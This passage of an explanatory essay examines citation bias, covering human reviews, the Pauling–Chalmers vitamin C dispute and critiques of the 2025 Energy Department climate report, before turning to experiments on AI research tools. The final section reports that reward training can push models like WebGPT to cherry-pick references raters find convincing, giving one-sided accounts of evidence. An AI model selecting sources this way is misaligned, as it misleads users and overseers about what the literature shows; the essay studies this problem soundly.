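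Papers that concluded that bisphenol A was harmful were about 1.5 times as likely to be cited as those that concluded it was not, and adjusting for study design made little difference. This shows citation bias across the literature, but there was no clear sign that individual authors chose studies to support their own results. The estimated effect of a cited paper's findings matching the citing authors' own was close to zero, although the data are also consistent with a modest preference for matching papers.

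Whether a paper was cited depended more on who wrote it than on what it found. Authors were about five times as likely to cite their own papers as other people's. Papers with a highly cited author were about three times as likely to be cited as those whose authors had few or no earlier citations in the network. The analysis did not examine why authors cited themselves, and self-citation is often reasonable, for example when a researcher refers to a method described in an earlier paper.

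### Pooled estimates

Duyx, Urlings and colleagues (2017), in *Scientific citations favor positive results*, reviewed 52 studies of citation bias from across the sciences. Of these, 29 found evidence of bias, 11 found none and 12 had mixed results. The evidence was strongest in biomedicine and weakest in the natural sciences. The table shows how many times as often positive articles were cited as other articles, under several definitions of "positive". The two middle rows come from Gøtzsche's summary of the review.

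| What counted as a positive article | Ratio of citations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Statistically significant results | 1.6 | 1.3–1.8 |
| Results that supported the authors' hypothesis | 1.8 | 1.4–2.4 |
| Results in a positive direction | 2.1 | 1.3–3.6 |
| An explicit conclusion that the hypothesis was supported | 2.7 | 2.0–3.7 |

If a literature contained equal numbers of positive and negative articles, the positive ones would receive about 62% of the citations at a ratio of 1.6 and 73% at a ratio of 2.7. The larger ratio for explicit conclusions suggests that people respond more to what authors say they found than to the statistical result. However, the two ratios may come from different groups of studies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

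The same research group later examined six areas of biomedical research and reported in 2021 that positive results, well-known authors and the choice of journal all seemed to make a citation more likely. Gøtzsche remarks that 12 of the 39 references in that paper were to work by its senior researcher, Lex Bouter, and that several were of doubtful relevance. Gøtzsche wrote or co-wrote eight of the 24 references in his own essay.

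Gøtzsche also found that the 2017 review had missed relevant papers. Duyx and colleagues described it as the first systematic review of citation bias and said that it took account of all the available evidence, but it included neither Gøtzsche's 1987 study nor the mite study. Gøtzsche ran one of the search terms from their protocol, `referenc* bias*`, in PubMed. The search returned both papers, which have "reference bias" in their titles. Three of the studies in the review cited the 1987 paper, so checking the reference lists, as Duyx and colleagues said they had done, should have turned it up.

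Either the search missed the two papers or someone wrongly rejected them during screening. Leaving them out probably had little effect on the pooled ratios, because both counted how many reference lists leaned each way and did not report how many citations each trial received, so they would have been difficult to include. But both papers are easy to find, so the review may have missed others too. Testing the search and screening on a few known studies could have revealed the problem.

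### Whether to adjust for journal prestige

Papers in prestigious journals receive more citations, and these journals may also be more likely to publish significant results. Researchers disagree about whether to adjust for journal prestige when they measure citation bias. Gøtzsche describes a 2013 study in which Jannot and colleagues examined 458 articles. Those with significant results received twice as many citations as the others, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the journals' impact factors, which measure how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles.

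An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are 100 significant and 100 non-significant studies, and prestigious journals publish 60 of the significant ones but only 20 of the others. Every article in a prestigious journal receives 50 citations, whatever its result, and every article elsewhere receives 10. The averages are then

- significant: 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 10 = 34 citations
- non-significant: 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 10 = 18 citations

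Studies with significant results receive almost twice as many citations overall, but adjusting for journal prestige would remove this difference because studies in the same kind of journal are cited equally often.

In a 2007 study of citations in psychiatry, Nieminen and colleagues argued that researchers should adjust for journal prestige because it is a confounder, a separate factor that could create a misleading association. Gøtzsche objects that prestige may be part of how the bias works. If a significant result gets a study into a better journal, and this brings it more citations, adjusting for the journal removes a real effect of the result. He notes that Jannot and colleagues recognised this problem themselves.

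Gøtzsche is right if the aim is to check whether the citations give readers a fair picture of the evidence. In the example, readers would see too many significant studies whether authors or journal editors were responsible. The adjusted figure is more useful for judging the authors, because it shows whether they still prefer significant results among studies with similar visibility. If larger or better studies are more likely both to find significant results and to appear in prestigious journals, neither figure is fully reliable, and a researcher would have to adjust for size and quality directly.

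Journal prestige does not seem to explain Gøtzsche's results for arthritis drugs. Of the 44 articles with a positive selection, 22 cited trials from more prestigious journals than the trials they left out, and 19 cited trials from less prestigious ones. The proportions were similar among the articles with a negative selection.

### Motive and study quality

Comparing the cited studies with those available cannot show whether an author left out a study deliberately, forgot it, never found it or copied an incomplete list from someone else. Gøtzsche considers some cases of citation bias serious enough to be scientific misconduct. He also cites a survey in which people attending research integrity conferences ranked selective citation as the most common form of misbehaviour, though the ranking was based on their opinions of how often it happens.

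Even when authors must have known about a study they omitted, their reasons for omitting it may be unclear. Two of the six critical papers in Greenberg's network came from the same laboratory as the four supportive ones. One of the two reported that immune cells produced β amyloid in several muscle diseases, which weakened the claim about muscle fibres. Its authors never cited these data again, although they cited other original experiments on the subject 104 times. But Greenberg suggests that researchers may seldom return to negative results simply because they have nothing more to say about them.

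Authors may also have a good reason to omit a study with poor methods. Gøtzsche limited this problem in 1987 by including only double-blind trials, but these can still differ in quality. He wrote in a later essay that better methods did not explain which trials authors cited, but in the original article he compared only the standing of the journals. More generally, Duyx and colleagues found in their review no relationship between research quality and the number of citations, so it seems unlikely that authors usually leave studies out because the research is weak.

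The quality of the trials does little to justify which ones the mite reviews cited. The most often cited trial appeared in 22 of the 35 reviews that cited trials and could have included it. It had only seven patients per group and measured a reaction to histamine instead of asthma symptoms. The paper reported a statistically significant benefit, but when Schmidt and Gøtzsche repeated the test using data from one of its graphs, the result was no longer significant.

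Some reviewers did give reasons for discounting the unfavourable evidence. One argued that few of the trials in the Cochrane review had reduced the amount of mite allergen in patients' homes. This is a reasonable objection, since a trial that leaves the allergen in place provides little evidence about the benefit of removing it. But the Cochrane reviewers had examined the trials that did reduce mites and found similar results. A reader would have to read the trials to decide who is right, because a careful reviewer and a selective one could end up with the same reference list.

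## Vitamin C and the 2025 US climate report, checked both ways

Critics went back to the studies themselves in two public disputes, one about whether vitamin C helps against colds and the other about a US government report on climate change. These disputes show how misreporting and omission can mislead readers, but not how often this happens, because critics examined these texts for being influential and controversial. Estimating a rate requires a sample of many texts, as in the audits of medical journals.

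### Pauling's case for vitamin C

In 1970 the chemist Linus Pauling, who had won Nobel prizes in chemistry and peace, published a popular book arguing that large doses of vitamin C could prevent and relieve colds. Pauling explains in *Ascorbic Acid and the Common Cold* that many people believed this but doctors and official bodies did not. The contradiction puzzled him, so he studied the published reports of controlled trials.

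He found four trials that compared vitamin C with a placebo. Harri Hemilä (2012), in *Meta-analyses on vitamin C and the common cold*, describes how Pauling combined their p-values in 1971 using Fisher's method. For k trials, this method calculates

X = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₖ).

If vitamin C had no effect in any of the trials, X would follow a chi-square distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. Pauling obtained a combined p-value of 0.0014 for the number of colds and 0.000022 for the total burden of illness, which reflects both the number and length of colds.

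A small combined p-value can come mostly from one trial. If one of four trials has a p-value of 0.001 and the other three have 0.5, X is about 18 and the combined p-value is about 0.02. The method also doesn't estimate how much vitamin C helps. The physician Thomas Chalmers, in *Effects of Ascorbic Acid on the Common Cold* (1975), criticised Pauling for combining p-values instead of differences in the number of colds.

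Pauling gave the most weight to a 1961 trial by Ritzel, according to *Vitamin C and Infections*. Ritzel gave 139 people at a ski camp a gram of vitamin C a day and 140 others a placebo, and the vitamin C group had fewer and shorter colds. Hemilä agrees with Pauling that vitamin C affects colds, but argues in *Vitamin C supplementation and the common cold* that Pauling was too bold in applying this result to everyone, since children at a ski camp are not typical of the population.

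### What Pauling left out

In the best-known charge of selective citation, the Dutch professor Paul Knipschild wrote that Pauling had quoted the medical literature selectively to support his theory in a later book, *How to Live Longer and Feel Better* (1986). Knipschild and his colleagues searched for evidence on both sides. According to Greenhalgh's summary in *How to read a paper* (1997), they found one or two trials that strongly suggested vitamin C could prevent colds, but far more that showed no benefit.

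Knipschild's group had already published a review of the subject (Kleijnen 1989). They found 61 trials through *Index Medicus*, a printed index of medical journals, and through reference lists, then selected the best using a list of quality criteria. Greenhalgh doesn't say how many trials on each side Pauling cited, so her summary isn't enough to compare his citation rates.

The book's date matters because Pauling could not have cited most of this evidence in 1971. His claims prompted many of the trials, and six of the twelve papers reporting the trials that Chalmers reviewed in 1975 came out after 1971 or were still in press. By 1986 Pauling had had years to take account of the trials.

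Chalmers also pointed out that in 1971 Pauling had left out the second of two trials by Cowan and colleagues, which was "entirely negative". Pauling's rule of using only trials with more than 100 mg of vitamin C a day would exclude it, since people in this trial took 25 to 50 mg along with several other vitamins. The rule is reasonable for testing large doses. But the trial dated from 1942, so Pauling could have known the result when he chose the threshold, and a reader can't tell whether that influenced him.

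### Errors in Chalmers's review

Chalmers reviewed 14 trials and set five aside as poorly controlled. In the better trials, people taking vitamin C had 0.09 fewer colds a year, and their colds were 0.11 days shorter. He concluded that such small benefits were not worth the possible risk of taking large doses for years.

Chalmers's review was influential. Hemilä and Herman (1995), in *Vitamin C and the Common Cold*, counted 61 citations of it by 1992, about twice as many as for one of Pauling's 1971 analyses. According to a later paper, *Vitamin C Can Shorten the Length of Stay in the ICU*, the American Medical Association relied entirely on the review for a 1987 statement that there was no reliable evidence that large doses prevented or shortened colds. Some medical reference works went further and cited Chalmers as evidence that vitamin C had no effect on colds. This misrepresents him, because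 he wrote that the data pointed to some effect on the severity of symptoms, though he thought it was small and might come from suggestion.

Hemilä and Herman compared Chalmers's figures with the original reports. They were not neutral, since Herman worked at the Linus Pauling Institute and they dedicated the article to Pauling. But anyone with the reports can check their findings. The clearest error they found concerns a four-group trial by Karlowski and colleagues among employees of the US National Institutes of Health.

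| Tablets taken every day | Extra tablets during a cold | People | Average length of a cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | Placebo | 46 | 7.14 days |
| Placebo | Vitamin C | 43 | 6.46 days |
| Vitamin C | Placebo | 44 | 6.71 days |
| Vitamin C | Vitamin C | 57 | 5.92 days |

Chalmers merged the first two groups and called them the placebo group, although 43 of these 89 people took vitamin C when they had a cold. Merging them can be a fair way to test the effect of the daily tablets, but the label is misleading. He also swapped the two groups' average cold lengths in his table. Colds lasted 6.8 days in the merged "placebo" group and 6.3 days in the vitamin C group, so the swap makes vitamin C appear to have made colds longer. Chalmers was a member of the team that ran the trial, as Hemilä (1996) points out, so he should have known it well.

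Chalmers also gave the average length of colds in Ritzel's trial as 1.35 days with vitamin C and 1.95 with placebo, but Ritzel had reported 1.8 and 2.6. For the two trials by Cowan, he gave the total school days lost when he should have given the days lost per cold.

Correcting these errors changes the result less than one might expect. Chalmers's average of 0.11 days comes from seven differences:

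(0.22 − 0.10 + 1.21 + 0.14 − 0.50 + 0.50 − 0.70) / 7 = 0.11.

The −0.50 comes from swapping the averages in the Karlowski trial. Changing it to +0.50 raises the overall average to 0.25 days, and also correcting the two Cowan figures raises it to 0.26. Chalmers listed Ritzel's trial in his table but left it out of this average. Adding it, and comparing only the first and last of Karlowski's four groups, brings the average to 0.42 days.

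Hemilä and Herman's own estimate was 0.93 days. Most of the remaining difference comes from their choice of trials. They averaged only trials that used at least a gram of vitamin C a day, which excluded both Cowan trials and one by Wilson. They also added a trial by Charleston and Clegg that found a clear benefit. Chalmers had classed it as poorly controlled, although its design was much like that of the Cowan trials, which he had accepted.

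But Hemilä and Herman also left an unfavourable result out of their average. In 1974 Anderson and colleagues reported a trial in which 860 people took between 1 and 5 grams a day. They stayed indoors with colds slightly longer than the people taking placebo. Hemilä and Herman list this trial in their table and note that the groups seemed to differ from the start, which is a fair reason for caution. Including it as one more comparison would reduce their estimate from 0.93 to 0.78 days.

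Reading the cited sources is therefore enough to show that Chalmers misreported several trials. It doesn't settle the larger disagreement about which trials and comparisons should count.

### What the later evidence supports

*Vitamin C for preventing and treating the common cold* (Hemilä and Chalker, 2013), the last published Cochrane review of the subject, covers trials found up to November 2012. Taking vitamin C regularly did not reduce the number of colds in the general population. It shortened colds by 7.7% in adults and 14.2% in children, according to figures in *Bias against Vitamin C in Mainstream Medicine*. For an adult with a seven-day cold, that is about half a day. Starting vitamin C after a cold had begun did not consistently help in the few trials that tested this.

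Vitamin C may still help prevent colds in people under heavy physical stress. In the 2007 edition of *Vitamin C for preventing and treating the common cold*, people taking vitamin C had 0.96 times the usual risk of catching a cold overall, but only half the usual risk in six trials of marathon runners, skiers and soldiers. This may help explain Ritzel's result at the ski camp.

Pauling was therefore wrong that vitamin C would prevent colds in most people, and Chalmers was right. Hemila (1998) accepts this, noting that none of the six largest trials found a significant effect on the number of colds. Pauling was right that regular vitamin C helps with colds, although the benefit is modest. Chalmers underestimated how much it shortens them, but half a day might not have changed his advice, since he was weighing the benefit against years of taking pills.

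The evidence on duration also helps reconcile two statements that seem to conflict. Knipschild's group found that most trials showed no benefit, while Hemilä and Herman wrote that all 21 placebo-controlled trials of at least a gram a day published since 1970 had found shorter or milder colds. Greenhalgh's summary is mainly about preventing colds, which is a different outcome. A small reduction in length can also fail to reach statistical significance in many trials, which one reviewer may count as showing no benefit and another as favourable. Hemilä and Herman also used a generous criterion, since a trial could qualify on either length or severity.

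Hemilä led the Cochrane review after years of arguing that Chalmers had underestimated vitamin C, so it is not an independent assessment of their dispute. Reassuringly, its figure of 7.7% for adults is well below the 21% he and Herman calculated in 1995, though the review also included lower doses. No update has been published since. Hemilä and Chalker prepared one in 2016, but Cochrane rejected it, for reasons Hemilä says had nothing to do with its scientific validity.

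### The Energy Department's climate report

On 23 July 2025 the US Department of Energy published *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had chosen its five authors, John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer, all of whom had questioned mainstream views on the dangers of climate change. They wrote the 140-page report in about two months. They argued that warming from carbon dioxide might do less economic damage than commonly believed, and that cutting emissions too aggressively could do more harm than good.

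The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited the report several times when it proposed to revoke its 2009 "endangerment finding", the conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. That finding was the legal basis for federal limits on emissions.

The climate news site Carbon Brief organised a check that started from the reference list. The report cited about 350 sources, of which about 240 were peer-reviewed papers. In *Factcheck*, Tandon, Hickman and colleagues describe emailing each paper's corresponding author, except in 20 cases where that person had also written the report. They asked each scientist to read the section that cited their work and identify anything false or misleading. Carbon Brief added comments from other experts, including some who had already criticised the report in public, and published more than 100 statements that scientists considered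 false or misleading.

That number is not an error rate, because scientists who saw nothing wrong had less reason to reply, and an unmarked page could be one that a cited author had called accurate or one that nobody had commented on. The cited authors knew their papers better than an ordinary rater would, but they also had a stake in how others used them. Delphine Deryng, for example, agreed that the report gave the general conclusions of her paper on crops and water, but she called the passage misleading because it did not mention how much the models disagreed.

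Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University and Robert Kopp organised the other large response. More than 85 scientists assessed the report against what they knew of research in their fields and submitted 439 pages during the public comment period. Michigan Public's *Dozens of scientists find errors in a new Energy Department climate report* describes their objection to a statement that there was no evidence of worsening "meteorological" drought, which means a lack of rain. They replied that heat and evaporation can also cause or worsen droughts, and that many studies had found that climate change was doing this.

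The two responses overlap because many of the same scientists contributed to both, and because Carbon Brief's definition of "misleading" included leaving out crucial details. Classifying the objections one at a time is therefore more useful.

| Subject | Objection | What exposes the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | The only study cited in a paragraph on growth concludes the opposite of what the paragraph claims. | Opening the cited source |
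| Climate models | The report reproduces one figure from a paper and leaves out the paper's main conclusion. | Reading the rest of the source |
| Deaths from heat and cold | The report correctly cites two studies but omits research on how warming will change the number of deaths. | An independent search |
| Cost of carbon emissions | The report omits the most influential papers and a recent synthesis of the estimates. | An independent search |

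The paragraph on growth stated that studies either found no evidence that emissions harm global growth or found poor countries as likely to benefit as rich ones. It cited only a 2024 paper by the economist Richard Tol. Tol replied that his paper found a negative effect on growth and did not support the claim about poor countries. This would count as a major quotation error in a medical audit.

The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather objected to the figure about models. He explains in Science Feedback's *Misleading U.S. Department of Energy climate report chooses bias over science* that it came from deep in the supplementary material of his paper, which concluded more broadly that old climate models had mostly performed well. A checker who only confirmed that the figure appeared in the source would have passed it.

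The report cited two studies for the statement that cold kills far more people than heat in most regions. Antonio Gasparrini, who wrote one of them, told Carbon Brief that the statement was true, and both citations would pass a fidelity check. But later research by him and others suggests that the fall in deaths from cold will not make up for the rise in deaths from heat as the climate warms.

One sentence about plants drew both kinds of objection. The report cited two papers as showing that the "greening" of the planet (an increase in vegetation) was continuing with no evidence of a slowdown. Deryng pointed out that, according to the abstract of one, drought had slowed the rate of greening, although the paper did find that greening was continuing. An anonymous scientist objected that the report did not mention a study which found that greening had reversed over 90% of the world's vegetated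 area around the year 2000. A reader can check Deryng's objection in a minute, but would have to find out what other studies of greening had concluded to assess the anonymous scientist's.

### Replies and a court ruling

The Energy Department did not address these objections in its replies. Its spokesman told NPR that department scientists and policy experts had reviewed the report, and the department sent Science Feedback only a statement about the authors' expertise. Travis Fisher, who coordinated the group's work, said the department would correct any errors and that he doubted any group could write 150 pages without some.

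He has a point about small errors. The glossary in Carbon Brief's own factcheck swaps the publication dates of two major climate assessments. But this does not excuse citing a paper for the opposite of its conclusion, and correcting misquotations would not add the missing studies.

The five authors had answered the charge of omission better in their preface, where they wrote that they could not review every topic in the time available and had chosen some that recent assessments had played down or left out. A text that openly presents a neglected side can be useful to readers who have also read the other side, but it is a poor basis for a government decision if officials treat it as a summary of the evidence.

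The Union of Concerned Scientists and the Environmental Defense Fund sued, alleging that Wright had broken the law by having the report written in secret by people with "only one point of view". The department disbanded the group in September 2025. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had violated the law on advisory committees in how it set up and ran the group. The ruling did not settle whether the report's citations were fair. In February 2026 the EPA revoked the endangerment finding, mainly on legal grounds.

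### Whether the critics chose their evidence too

Supporters of the report could also accuse its critics of cherry-picking. The critics were mostly scientists who disagreed with it, and they sometimes recommended their own research. Carbon Brief noted that almost 10% of the report's references were to work by its own authors, but the economist Gernot Wagner said it should have cited a synthesis that he had helped write. The critics may still be right, but a reader who doesn't know the field has to trust them about what a fair selection would look like.

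A fair report would also omit many studies, so naming a missing one does little to answer the accusation. Joanna Haigh of Imperial College London criticised the section on the sun's influence for ignoring temperature trends since about 2000, and mentioned a new paper on solar output. Science Feedback then called the omission of recent papers such as this one a clear example of the report's unscientific approach. But the paper came out in 2025, the same year as the report, so under the two-year rule that Gøtzsche used for drug trials, its omission would not count against the report's authors.

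The climate scientist John Kennedy complained that the report's discussion of ocean acidification had only 12 references, in a field that produced about 300 papers a year between 2006 and 2015. The count alone is weak evidence of bias, but Kennedy also pointed out that the subject has many recent reviews and meta-analyses, which the authors could have cited.

With a documented search, the critics could have shown how they found the missing studies and how they treated studies that supported the report. They had little chance to do this for the whole report, because it covers dozens of questions that would each need a systematic review, and the comment period lasted 30 days. Dessler compared the report with the assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a United Nations body whose reports involve hundreds of scientists and several rounds of review. Those assessments are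 the most obvious outside standard, but the report challenges them, so its authors would be unlikely to accept them as a neutral list of the evidence.

The dispute over the cost of carbon emissions is the easiest of these to settle. Economists estimate the "social cost of carbon", the damage done by each extra tonne of carbon dioxide. Tol counted 446 papers with estimates and wrote that "cherry-picking may be a better term than review" for the report's section on them. The synthesis that Wagner recommended combined 1,823 estimates from 147 studies with a survey of experts, and its average was $283 a tonne. The range was $32 to $874, so citing some low estimates is not in itself a sign of bias. But a reader who trusts neither Wagner nor the report could separate the high estimates in the 147 studies from the low ones and count how many of each the report cites.

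## Experiments on how AI systems choose what to cite

Citation choices are easier to study in AI systems than in human authors. When a human author leaves out a study, a checker has to work out afterwards what the author could have cited. With an AI system, an experimenter can fix the available documents in advance, record which ones the system opens, and repeat the search with one thing changed. Some developers also publish what they rewarded in training, which suggests what kind of selection to expect.

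### Rewards for convincing sources

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an early language model from OpenAI that searched the web and cited what it found. The model, a version of GPT-3, ran searches, followed links and copied passages from web pages, then wrote an answer with those passages as its references. People compared pairs of answers, and the team trained a "reward model" to predict which answer people would prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and gave the one the reward model scored highest.

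The raters marked whether each claim in an answer had support, either from a reliable reference or because it was common knowledge. They did not have to research the question themselves, which Nakano and colleagues thought would be difficult and subjective. This is a sensible way to get consistent ratings, since it is much easier to judge whether a passage supports a claim than whether the claim is true. But like any fidelity check, it does not show what the model left out.

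Suppose someone asks whether the reading programme from the earlier example works, when 20 studies are favourable and 20 are not. An AI system could answer that it works and cite three favourable studies, or answer that the evidence is mixed and cite two studies on each side. Every claim in both answers has support, and the first answer is shorter and clearer. A rater who doesn't know about the unfavourable studies has no reason to mark the first answer down. If raters prefer answers like this, training will make such answers more common.

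Picking the best of 64 answers can add to the problem. If each answer cites three of the 40 studies at random, and 20 of the 40 are favourable, only about 12% of answers will cite only favourable studies, since C(20, 3) / C(40, 3) ≈ 0.12. But the chance that at least one of the 64 does so is over 99.9%. A reward model that scores one-sided answers higher will therefore nearly always have one to select.

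Nakano and colleagues wrote that their way of training WebGPT "incentivizes models to cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing", whether or not the selection represents the evidence fairly. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions built into a question, and they expected the problem to grow with more capable models and more subjective questions. They did not report how often WebGPT's references were one-sided.

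In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) prevented DeepMind's GopherCite from misquoting sources by restricting its quotations to text copied from a page it had retrieved. Raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to support it. The best versions passed both tests on 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that asked for explanations.

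The reward model for GopherCite was given the answer and the chosen quotation but not the rest of the source, because the team wanted it to have the same information as a human user. It was therefore no better able than the raters to detect what a quotation left out. A supported answer can also be false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a passage containing the company's slogan. On a set of questions designed to attract common misconceptions, raters judged 59% of its answers plausible and supported but only 22% truthful and informative.

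Menick and colleagues also warn that a single study can look convincing to a reader who doesn't know that several others failed to replicate it. Like Nakano and colleagues, they suggest debate as a remedy, though neither team tested it. In a debate, models look for evidence both for and against a claim. A model arguing against the answer would gain by finding the failed replications, so the rater wouldn't have to find them.

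Debate could expose an omission and still misrepresent the literature. If 36 studies support a claim and four do not, each side can present three good studies, and the rater will see an even split. To correct that impression, one side would have to show how many studies in the whole literature support the claim and how many do not, and the rater would need a way to check those counts.

### What newer training rewards

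Developers of deep research tools, which search, read sources and write long cited reports, now often reward a model for meeting a checklist of criteria. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way. To make each training task, a language model split a topic into narrower questions and retrieved documents for each one from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers. It used these documents to write a research question and a checklist with an average of seven criteria. A second model checked the result.

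During training, the reward for a report had four parts.

| Part | Weight | What earned a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 0.5 | Stating the facts and making the comparisons that the criteria ask for |
| Format | 0.2 | Following the expected structure and including citations |
| Citations | 0.2 | Citing relevant sources that support the claims, with valid references spread through the report |
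| Searching | 0.1 | Using the search and reading tools at least six times |

The citation score includes a measure that Zhu and colleagues call "citation recall", which is the extent to which claims have the support they need, not the share of relevant sources that a report cites. The score also rises with the number of different sources, up to six. A report on the reading programme could earn full marks whether it cited six favourable studies or three from each side. No part of the reward compares the sources the model cited with those it left out.

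The checklist comes closest to testing whether a report represents the literature. The language model is instructed to cover alternatives, risks and failures when it splits up a topic, so a report that ignores a programme's drawbacks may lose points. This is an improvement on rewarding support alone. However, the checklist depends on the documents that the first search retrieved, and if these don't include the unfavourable studies, the criteria probably won't either. A report can also satisfy a criterion about drawbacks with one sentence, even if unfavourable studies make up half the literature.

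Zhu and colleagues tested their checklists by changing three to five facts in each of 750 reports. The original report scored higher than the altered one 93.9% of the time, compared with 86.8% on checklists that a model wrote starting from the research question. This shows that Zhu and colleagues' checklists are good at detecting factual errors. To test whether they also detect unrepresentative reports, one could delete the contrary evidence from a report and see whether its score falls.

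### Faithfulness and recall in a small model

Many tests of research tools also combine several qualities in one score. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, separated two of them in an experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model that runs on a laptop. The experiment used 63 recent papers on machine learning and language technology. Each paper's title and abstract became a research question, which the model had to answer in a brief with citations. The model could search 1,062 documents, consisting of the 63 papers and everything they cited. The reference set for each task was the papers that the original paper cited, about 18 on average.

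Chaganti used three measures:

- faithfulness = cited claims that their source supports / all cited claims
- citation recall = papers in the reference set that the brief cites / all papers in the reference set
- trustworthy coverage = faithfulness × citation recall

For example, if a brief's sources support 12 of its 20 cited claims and it cites 8 of the 20 papers in the reference set, its faithfulness is 0.6, its recall is 0.4 and its coverage is 0.24. An automatic judge decided whether each source supported the claim it was cited for.

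The experiment varied how much of each source the model saw while writing, from 400 to 1,500 characters. It also varied whether the model used whatever its search retrieved or papers that Chaganti gave it from the reference set. The table shows averages over the 63 tasks.

| Sources | Characters shown | Faithfulness | Citation recall | Trustworthy coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved by search | 400 | 0.446 | 0.403 | 0.179 |
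| Retrieved by search | 1,500 | 0.581 | 0.396 | 0.222 |
| Supplied from the reference set | 400 | 0.367 | 0.625 | 0.225 |
| Supplied from the reference set | 1,500 | 0.580 | 0.604 | 0.328 |

When the model used retrieved sources, showing it more of each paper raised faithfulness from 0.45 to 0.58. Recall stayed near 0.40 because the model could not cite papers that the search had missed. The search found fewer than half of the papers in the reference set, and the model cited most of those. When Chaganti supplied the papers directly, recall was about 0.6, but faithfulness at 1,500 characters was the same as with retrieved sources.

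Faithfulness scores from a second automatic judge also rose with the amount of text shown, although the two conditions did not match as closely. Even in the best result, about four in ten cited claims lacked support. That is poor, but the model was very small, and larger ones may do much better.

Chaganti also tried repairing the model's finished briefs by removing unsupported claims, rewriting them or attaching different sources. These repairs raised faithfulness but lowered recall, so trustworthy coverage stayed near 0.19. Human authors face the same trade-off when they correct a misquotation by deleting the sentence.

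### When the standard is another author's reference list

Reference lists are a convenient standard for citation recall. They exist for millions of papers, people who know the subject wrote them, and an experimenter can't adjust them to suit a result. But recall against a reference list measures how well a system agrees with the people who wrote the list, and they may have cited selectively.

Measuring an AI system's recall against a review's reference list can be misleading. For example, the review of the reading programme cites 9 of the 20 favourable studies and 1 of the 20 unfavourable ones. Suppose three AI systems each cite ten studies, and a researcher measures their recall against this review's list.

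| Studies the system cites | Expected recall | Share of its studies that are favourable |
|---|---|---|
| The same ten as the review | 100% | 90% |
| Ten favourable studies at random | 45% | 100% |
| Five from each side at random | 25% | 50% |

The fair system gets the lowest score. The completely one-sided system scores higher because nearly all the studies on the review's list are favourable. A system trained to raise this score would learn to reproduce the review's selection.

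Most reference lists are probably not this slanted, and in machine learning many citations are to methods and datasets that don't support either side of a dispute. But human authors tend to favour positive results, and they cite their own papers far more often than other people's, so a standard based on their reference lists will reward some of the same habits.

Chaganti's collection of documents contains only the 63 starting papers and the papers they cited. Any other relevant study is missing, so the test can't show whether a system would have found it. The list of included studies from a good systematic review would be a better standard, though it would limit the test to questions that someone has reviewed.

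### Eleven models that prefer the same papers

Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, studied how models choose which relevant papers to cite, separately from how they find them. They collected 120 papers on knowledge distillation, a technique in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. For each prompt, they showed a model 30 of these papers at random and asked for a short review or position piece that cited at most ten. The model saw the real titles and abstracts, but with invented author names, shuffled years, and no information about journals or citation counts.

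Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each answered 120 prompts, with a limit of ten citations per answer. The 12 papers each model cited most received between 23.3% and 30.2% of its citations, compared with the 15.6% expected if it had chosen at random from the same papers. Each model also left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, although every paper appeared in about 30 prompts. Without the citation limit, models cited between 22 and 27 of the 30 papers in each prompt and showed no measurable preference.

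The models also largely preferred the same papers. The average correlation between two models' citation rates for the 120 papers was 0.65, and models from different companies agreed nearly as closely as models from the same company. Rewording the abstracts hardly changed the choices of the model that Alemohammad and colleagues tested. When they paired each title and abstract with a different author and year, the model still tended to prefer the same titles and abstracts. The models tended to favour papers about core methods and theory over applied work.

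Eight experts who answered 53 of the same prompts showed no comparable preference. The 12 papers they cited most received 18.9% of their citations, compared with the 18.7% expected by chance for this smaller number of prompts. Alemohammad and colleagues estimate that any preference the experts shared was at most 7.5% as strong as the average model's. These results are weak evidence about experts in general, because one person answered 41 of the 53 prompts.

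It is unclear why the models agree. They may have learned from their training data which papers researchers cite, or they may use similar criteria for what a citable paper looks like. Their agreement was much weaker when they chose among papers that AI models had written for the experiment, with a correlation of 0.20 compared with 0.68 for real papers. This fits the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

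Because of this agreement, an AI system used to check another may overlook the same papers. Dividing the prompts equally among all eleven models removed only 28% of the excess overlap between their reference lists, and the best combination still left about 55% of it. Two models with the same preferences will also choose many of the same studies, so capture-recapture would underestimate how many are missing.

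Alemohammad and colleagues measured concentration, meaning how unevenly citations are spread. They did not sort the papers by their findings, so none of this shows that the models favour one side of a question. If every model always cited the same ten studies of the reading programme, five favourable and five unfavourable, the four most cited studies, a tenth of the literature, would receive 40% of all citations. Citations would be extremely concentrated, but every reader would still get a balanced picture.

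Now suppose the models cite every favourable study 1.6 times as often as every unfavourable one, the ratio that Duyx and colleagues found for statistically significant results in human citations. Over many texts, the four most cited studies would receive

4 × 1.6 / (20 × 1.6 + 20 × 1) ≈ 12%

of the citations, hardly more than the 10% they would get under equal treatment. But, as in the earlier calculation, 62% of the citations would go to favourable studies. Measuring concentration would probably miss this slant, so a checker would have to classify the studies by result.

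Concentration can still lead to a slant if the papers that models leave out tend to have different results from the ones they cite. For example, inventors of teaching methods might report better results than schools that try the methods later. Models that cite papers about core methods more often could then present too favourable a picture, even if they don't choose papers based on the results.

### How early evidence steers a search

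In the experiment on knowledge distillation, the models received all 30 papers at once, but a deep research tool reads a few documents at a time, and each one can affect what it does next. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways this can happen. After reading a favourable document, an agent may write queries that find similar ones, open the results that agree with it, and stop before reaching any contrary evidence.

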